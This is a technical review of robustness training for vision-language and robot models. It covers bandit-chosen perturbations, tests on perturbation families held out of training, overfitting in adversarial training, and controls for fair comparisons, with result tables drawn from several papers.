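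score = rᵢ + α √(ln n / nᵢ)

Here rᵢ is how much the perturbation has recently raised the loss, n is the number of steps so far, and nᵢ is how often the program has chosen that perturbation. The program picks the perturbation with the highest score. Suppose that after 100 steps it has used noise 50 times, with r = 0.2, and reworded instructions 5 times, with r = 0.1. With α = 1, noise scores 0.50 and rewording scores 1.06, so the program picks rewording next even though it has recently raised the loss less. The second term gives perturbations a higher score when the program has rarely tried them.

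The full method also uses PGD to alter the camera image and the robot's target movements. Guo and colleagues tested it in simulation with 17 kinds of perturbation. The table shows the average success rate across all 17 and the individual rates for three of them. "Irrelevant objects" means three unrelated objects near the target, and "distracting instructions" contain irrelevant remarks or typing errors.

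| Training of π0 | Average of all 17 | Irrelevant objects | Distracting instructions | Dead pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | 62.6% | 93.1% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| Randomly chosen perturbations | 61.8% | 80.8% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Full method without the bandit | 69.3% | 91.2% | 74.6% | 78.5% |
| Full method | 76.6% | 94.2% | 80.2% | 93.8% |

The last two rows give the closest comparison of training with and without selecting perturbations by how much they harm the model. The bandit added 7.3 points on average, 3.0 points with irrelevant objects, and 5.6 points with distracting instructions. In the text and equations, the bandit's reward is higher for perturbations that raise the loss, but in the pseudocode its reward is the negative loss, which would favor the least harmful ones. This makes it less certain that choosing harmful perturbations caused the gain, though the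 minus sign may just be a slip in the pseudocode.

For irrelevant objects and distracting instructions, the bandit mostly kept the rest of the training from doing harm. The full method was only about one point better on each than no robustness training. Random perturbations made the robot much worse at both, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting to a few easy perturbations. Most of the improvement was on other types of perturbation, and Gaussian noise and dead pixels alone accounted for almost half of the total gain.

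OpenVLA, a weaker robot model, had more room for improvement. The full method raised its success rate from 72.3% to 77.0% with irrelevant objects and from 49.3% to 64.5% with distracting instructions. Guo and colleagues don't report a version of OpenVLA trained without the bandit, so we can't attribute these gains to the choice of perturbations.

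## Tests on kinds of perturbation left out of training

Training on one family of perturbations can teach a model to handle that family and little else. To detect this overfitting, researchers train on some families, test on those and on others, and compare the gains. For example, a VLM trained on pictures with pasted objects might gain 30 points on new pictures of that kind but only 3 on misleading captions, a held-out family.

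| Test | Accuracy before | After | Gain | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 85% | 85% | 0 | – |
| Pasted objects (trained) | 50% | 80% | 30 | 30 / 35 = 86% |
| Misleading captions (held out) | 60% | 63% | 3 | 3 / 25 = 12% |

This model has learned to cope with pasted objects but not with distraction in general. However, a 3-point gain doesn't always mean poor transfer. If the captions had lowered accuracy only to 81%, the same gain would have recovered three quarters of the loss.

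Two more copies of the model help to interpret the result. One trains for equally long on unaltered examples, and if it also gains 3 points on the captions, the pasted objects contributed nothing. The other trains on misleading captions. If it reaches 80%, the model can learn to handle them, but training on pasted objects did not teach it to. If it reaches only 64%, they are hard to handle even after training on them directly.

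The gain could also be luck. If the test has 500 questions and training switches 10% of the answers between right and wrong, the standard error of the gain is about 1.4 points.

### Four meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Papers use "out-of-distribution" for several kinds of new test. If the training data had small icons pasted into the corners of everyday photographs, any of these could qualify:

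| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Severity | The same icons at three times the size |
| Recipe | An unrelated photograph beside the original |
| Dataset | The same icons on medical images |
| Modality | An irrelevant sentence in the question |

Only tests that use a new method of generating perturbations or a new modality can detect overfitting to one family of perturbations. Huynh and colleagues tested their models on new benchmarks and new numbers of distractor images, but every distractor was still an unrelated picture.

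*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that the severity level of a corruption often doesn't match how difficult it is for VLMs, and that different model families have different weaknesses. A kind of corruption left out of fine-tuning, such as JPEG compression, may still have appeared in the images the model learned from earlier. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that VLMs resist many common corruptions fairly well, presumably because their huge training sets already contain them.

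### Training on one noise and testing on another

Most of the evidence on kinds of perturbation left out of training comes from image classifiers. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate classifier from scratch on each of several distortions, using photographs in 16 everyday categories such as dog and car. Each classifier did better than people on its own distortion. Two of the distortions were salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. They look much alike to a person, but the classifier trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise.

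In a leave-one-family-out test, one classifier was trained on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both became accurate on all eight of their training conditions but classified only 11% to 14% of pictures correctly when tested on the noise left out of their training. Guessing would give about 6%, and a classifier trained on the missing noise got more than 70%.

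Noise training transferred better in Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned an existing classifier, ResNet-50, adding noise to only half of the pictures and tuning its strength. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used much stronger noise. They tested on ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions, three of them noise and the rest blur, weather effects and digital changes such as compression. The noise column below is calculated from the two averages they report.

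| Training of ResNet-50 | Three noise corruptions | Other twelve | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% | 42.3% | 39.2% |
| Gaussian noise, one strength | 59% | 47.1% | 49.4% |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 65% | 45.2% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial noise | 65% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial pixel changes | 18% | 32.0% | 29.1% |

Training with Gaussian noise of a single strength raised accuracy by about 32 points on noise and 4.8 points on the other kinds of perturbation. The average gain of 10.2 points over all fifteen kinds does not show this difference.

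To generate the adversarial noise, a small network learns the noise distribution that most disrupts the classifier. It draws each pixel's noise independently and without using the image, so it can't build the precise patterns that PGD finds. On the other twelve corruptions, this search scored only 0.6 points higher than tuned Gaussian noise.

The last row is for a classifier that other researchers had trained against pixel attacks. It scored poorly mostly because its clean accuracy was lower, at 60.5% compared with 75.2% for the ordinary classifier in the same test. Under corruption it kept 48% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary classifier kept 52%.

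### Similarity between training and test

Removing the exact test corruption from the training data may not make a test independent. If a program overlays several shifted copies of a picture, the result looks like motion blur, even though the program contains no blur operation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured such similarities by recording how each alteration changes a classifier's internal features on average, then calculating the distance from each test corruption to the nearest of 100,000 sampled training alterations.

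They did this for 512 training recipes, one for each subset of nine basic operations. A shorter distance generally went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions, but it was weak for brightness.

Mintun and colleagues then chose ten new corruptions that were far from those in ImageNet-C by this measure but about equally hard for an ordinary classifier. In the table, AutoAugment applies combinations of operations chosen to improve clean accuracy, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of the image. The last row is a version of Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise in which the noise in neighboring pixels can be correlated.

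| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix seem equally good. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its improvement and Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. Adversarial noise falls in between, so searching for the worst noise didn't prevent overfitting to noise. (Its classifier had somewhat different training settings from the others.)

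Even in a test on ten new corruptions, one or two of them can change the conclusion. Without two of them, a kind of noise and a checkerboard that covers parts of the picture, Patch Gaussian's error is 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

### When adversarial training overfits

PGD training can also become too specialized. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on small pixel changes and tested them on six other attacks, including worst-case versions of fog, snow, JPEG compression and stretching. They scored each classifier's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy that training on that attack could achieve, so a score of 100 means the classifier does as well as one trained on that attack.

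| Training budget (0–255 scale) | Clean accuracy | Score on the training attack | Average score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Scores on the training attack and the other attacks both rise up to a budget of 4. From 4 to 16, the score on the training attack rises by 17 points, while the average on the other attacks falls by almost 5. A developer who tested only on the training attack would therefore pick a budget too large for the others. The fall may partly reflect lower clean accuracy, and even the largest budget gives better results than no adversarial training, so this conflict is much milder than the one Tramèr and Boneh proved for their two adversaries.

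The strength of the distortion also matters, since one classifier seemed to resist slight stretching but failed under heavy stretching. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, used 32 attacks of five types and found that training against stretching sometimes weakened resistance to other types.

A smaller budget can also be better for ordinary corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that earlier studies found adversarial training useless or harmful because they used existing models trained with large budgets. On the small images of CIFAR-10, average accuracy under 15 corruptions was 74.6% after ordinary training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. On larger images from 100 ImageNet classes, however,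 even the best budget raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7%. VLMs use large images, so the CIFAR-10 result is a poor guide to how much they would gain.

Kireev and colleagues also describe overfitting to the method used to find perturbations. Some training methods save time by replacing PGD with a single large gradient step. The classifier may then resist the single-step attack but still fail against PGD with the same limit on perturbation size, which is known as catastrophic overfitting.

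Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, studied a separate problem they call robust overfitting, in which a model overfits to attacks on its training pictures rather than to a kind of attack. Past a certain point, more PGD training kept lowering the loss on attacked training pictures but raised the error on attacked test pictures. That error rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training on CIFAR-10, and from 62.7% to about 85% on ImageNet.

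Stopping training earlier was the simplest remedy, and no other remedy tested did better on its own. With early stopping, plain PGD training had an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for a newer method. An apparent difference between two training methods may therefore come from when each one stopped. Robust overfitting can also look like poor transfer to new kinds of perturbation, unless researchers also test the kind used in training on new images.

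### Held-out families in vision-language models

Xie and colleagues apply this design in robot trials to models that take both images and text. Training recovered 91% of the success rate that OpenVLA had lost to the text perturbations used in training, and 43% of what it had lost to the held-out ones. Robustness transferred far better here than it did between two kinds of noise in the tests by Geirhos and colleagues.

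The held-out figure averages five different perturbations. OpenVLA's success rate rose by 27 points when the instruction came with a description of the surroundings and by 15 with a description of irrelevant objects. It rose by only 4 or 5 points when the instruction described a position or an object slightly inaccurately, or was repeated in other words. Repetition had lowered the success rate by only about 8 points to begin with.

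For images, the same trials show little about transfer because the held-out noise did almost no harm before training. It also used the same four kinds of noise as the training data (Gaussian, uniform, speckle, and salt-and-pepper) and differed only in changing from frame to frame.

Results were mixed when models were tested on a stronger version of a perturbation used in training. Under mild Gaussian noise, π0 had a success rate of about 92% both before and after training. Under the stronger noise used to compare methods, training raised its success rate from 51.4% to 81.3%. OpenVLA's success rate stayed near zero under that stronger noise, although it was trained on the same kinds of perturbation.

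Xie and colleagues also tested perturbations of text and pictures together, which their training had introduced in separate stages. Before training, OpenVLA succeeded 35.8% of the time when random parts of the picture were covered, and only 6.0% when gibberish was also added after the instruction. After training, the rates were 39.8% and 32.8%. Training had made the gibberish much less harmful, even when the picture was incomplete, but the model still performed poorly with incomplete pictures.

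The closest evidence on misleading text inside pictures comes from the audit by Jia and colleagues, in which encoders trained against pixel attacks showed no general benefit. That audit mostly tested image encoders with separate components attached, so a complete VLM might behave differently. Tests on held-out corruptions can't replace this kind of test, because Sun and colleagues found that models with similar resistance to corruptions can differ in their resistance to distractors.

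The pattern from image classification holds for text in a milder form. Whether it holds for distractor images remains the largest gap, since neither Huynh and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested transfer from one kind of visual distractor to another.

### Remedies

Adding more families of perturbations to training helps when one of them resembles the test perturbation. Mintun and colleagues trained a classifier on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, a kind of salt-and-pepper noise, and found that its error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise had almost disappeared from the mixture. A broad collection can thus cover many cases with little training on each, which may be why AugMix transferred better than Patch Gaussian.

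The variety of perturbation families used in training matters more than their number. Geirhos and colleagues trained classifiers on all but one of their distortions, and the classifiers still failed on the noise left out of training. Kang, Sun and colleagues trained on two attacks at once, one that limits the change to each pixel and one that limits the total change. This took twice the computation and raised the best average score on held-out attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Both attacks make small pixel changes, so the second added little variety.

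The evidence for training on mixed severities is weaker than it seems. In the ResNet-50 table, training on five strengths of Gaussian noise gave better results than training on one when the test corruption was noise, but worse results on the other corruptions. The five strengths were all weaker than the best single strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

Including unaltered pictures in training has more support. Kireev and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on noisy pictures had its lowest loss when the test noise was about as strong as the training noise. It did worse with less noise as well as with more, because random noise in thousands of pixel values almost always has nearly the same total size, so the training data contained hardly any slightly noisy pictures. On the 100 ImageNet classes, adding noise to every training picture gave 46.7% accuracy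 under corruption, below ordinary training, while adding it to half of them gave 55.2%. However, these averages include noise corruptions, and clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower with the half-and-half mixture.

Gradually increasing the severity of perturbations may also help. When Xie and colleagues sampled perturbations without this schedule, OpenVLA's success rate fell by 4 points each on held-out text and held-out pictures.

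A consistency penalty gave one of the largest improvements on corruptions that training had left out. On the 100 ImageNet classes, AugMix alone reached 52.3% accuracy under corruption, and adding the Jensen–Shannon penalty raised this to 59.3%. Clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points, so most of the gain was in robustness. But the penalty takes more computation per picture because it compares the original with two altered copies. AugMix without the penalty might also improve with that much extra training. In VLMs, Huynh and colleagues found that a consistency penalty raised accuracy about equally with and without distractors.

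**Changing adversaries.** Rusak and colleagues regularly replaced their noise generator with a new one, and applied noise from earlier generators to 20% of the training pictures so that the classifier would stay robust to it. Without this replay, accuracy on the twelve other corruptions fell from 47.7% to 46.5%. Tuned Gaussian noise achieved 47.1%, so the small advantage of the adversarial search depended on the replay.

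An attack can also perturb a model's internal features, much as Cai and colleagues changed embeddings. Kireev and colleagues altered the outputs of several layers without requiring that a real image could produce the altered values. Adding this to AugMix with its penalty raised accuracy on corrupted images of the 100 ImageNet classes from 59.3% to 61.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.4% to 87.1%. Heuristic and adversarial training can therefore complement each other, at least on corruptions.

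### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires training each method with the same amount of computation. Geirhos and colleagues found that classifiers trained on two distortions did better than those trained on one, but the classifiers trained on two also had 200 passes through the data instead of 100. A classifier trained on uniform noise alone also improved with 200 passes, so the second distortion may have contributed little. Adversarial methods make this problem worse because searching for perturbations takes extra computation. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 0.8 hours, single-step adversarial training took 1.3 hours, and an older method based on perceptual similarity took 9.4 hours.

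The model trained on unaltered data should use the same questions, starting model and stopping rule as the model trained on augmented data. The stopping rule matters because robust overfitting can make the last checkpoint much worse than an earlier one.

Random noise used as a control for PGD has to be the same size as the PGD perturbation. If PGD changes each of d numbers by the full budget ε, the perturbation has length ε√d. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ typically has length σ√d, so the matching control uses σ = ε. Cai and colleagues used much larger noise.

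Random noise of the same size as the adversarial change may do almost nothing, though, so comparing the two at equal size isn't a fair test of noise as a remedy. Rusak and colleagues got their best results with σ = 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, far above any budget used for PGD. A study therefore needs two noise controls, one that matches the adversarial change in size and one whose strength is tuned as carefully as the PGD budget.

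Researchers must not tune a method's settings on the families of perturbation used for the final test. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting perturbations the way researchers split data, with some for training, some for choosing settings and some for the final test. For VLMs, the families might be image noise, pasted objects, extra photographs, misleading captions and irrelevant sentences. If each family is held out once for the final test and another is used to choose the settings, each method takes five training runs, or fifteen if each run is repeated with three random seeds.
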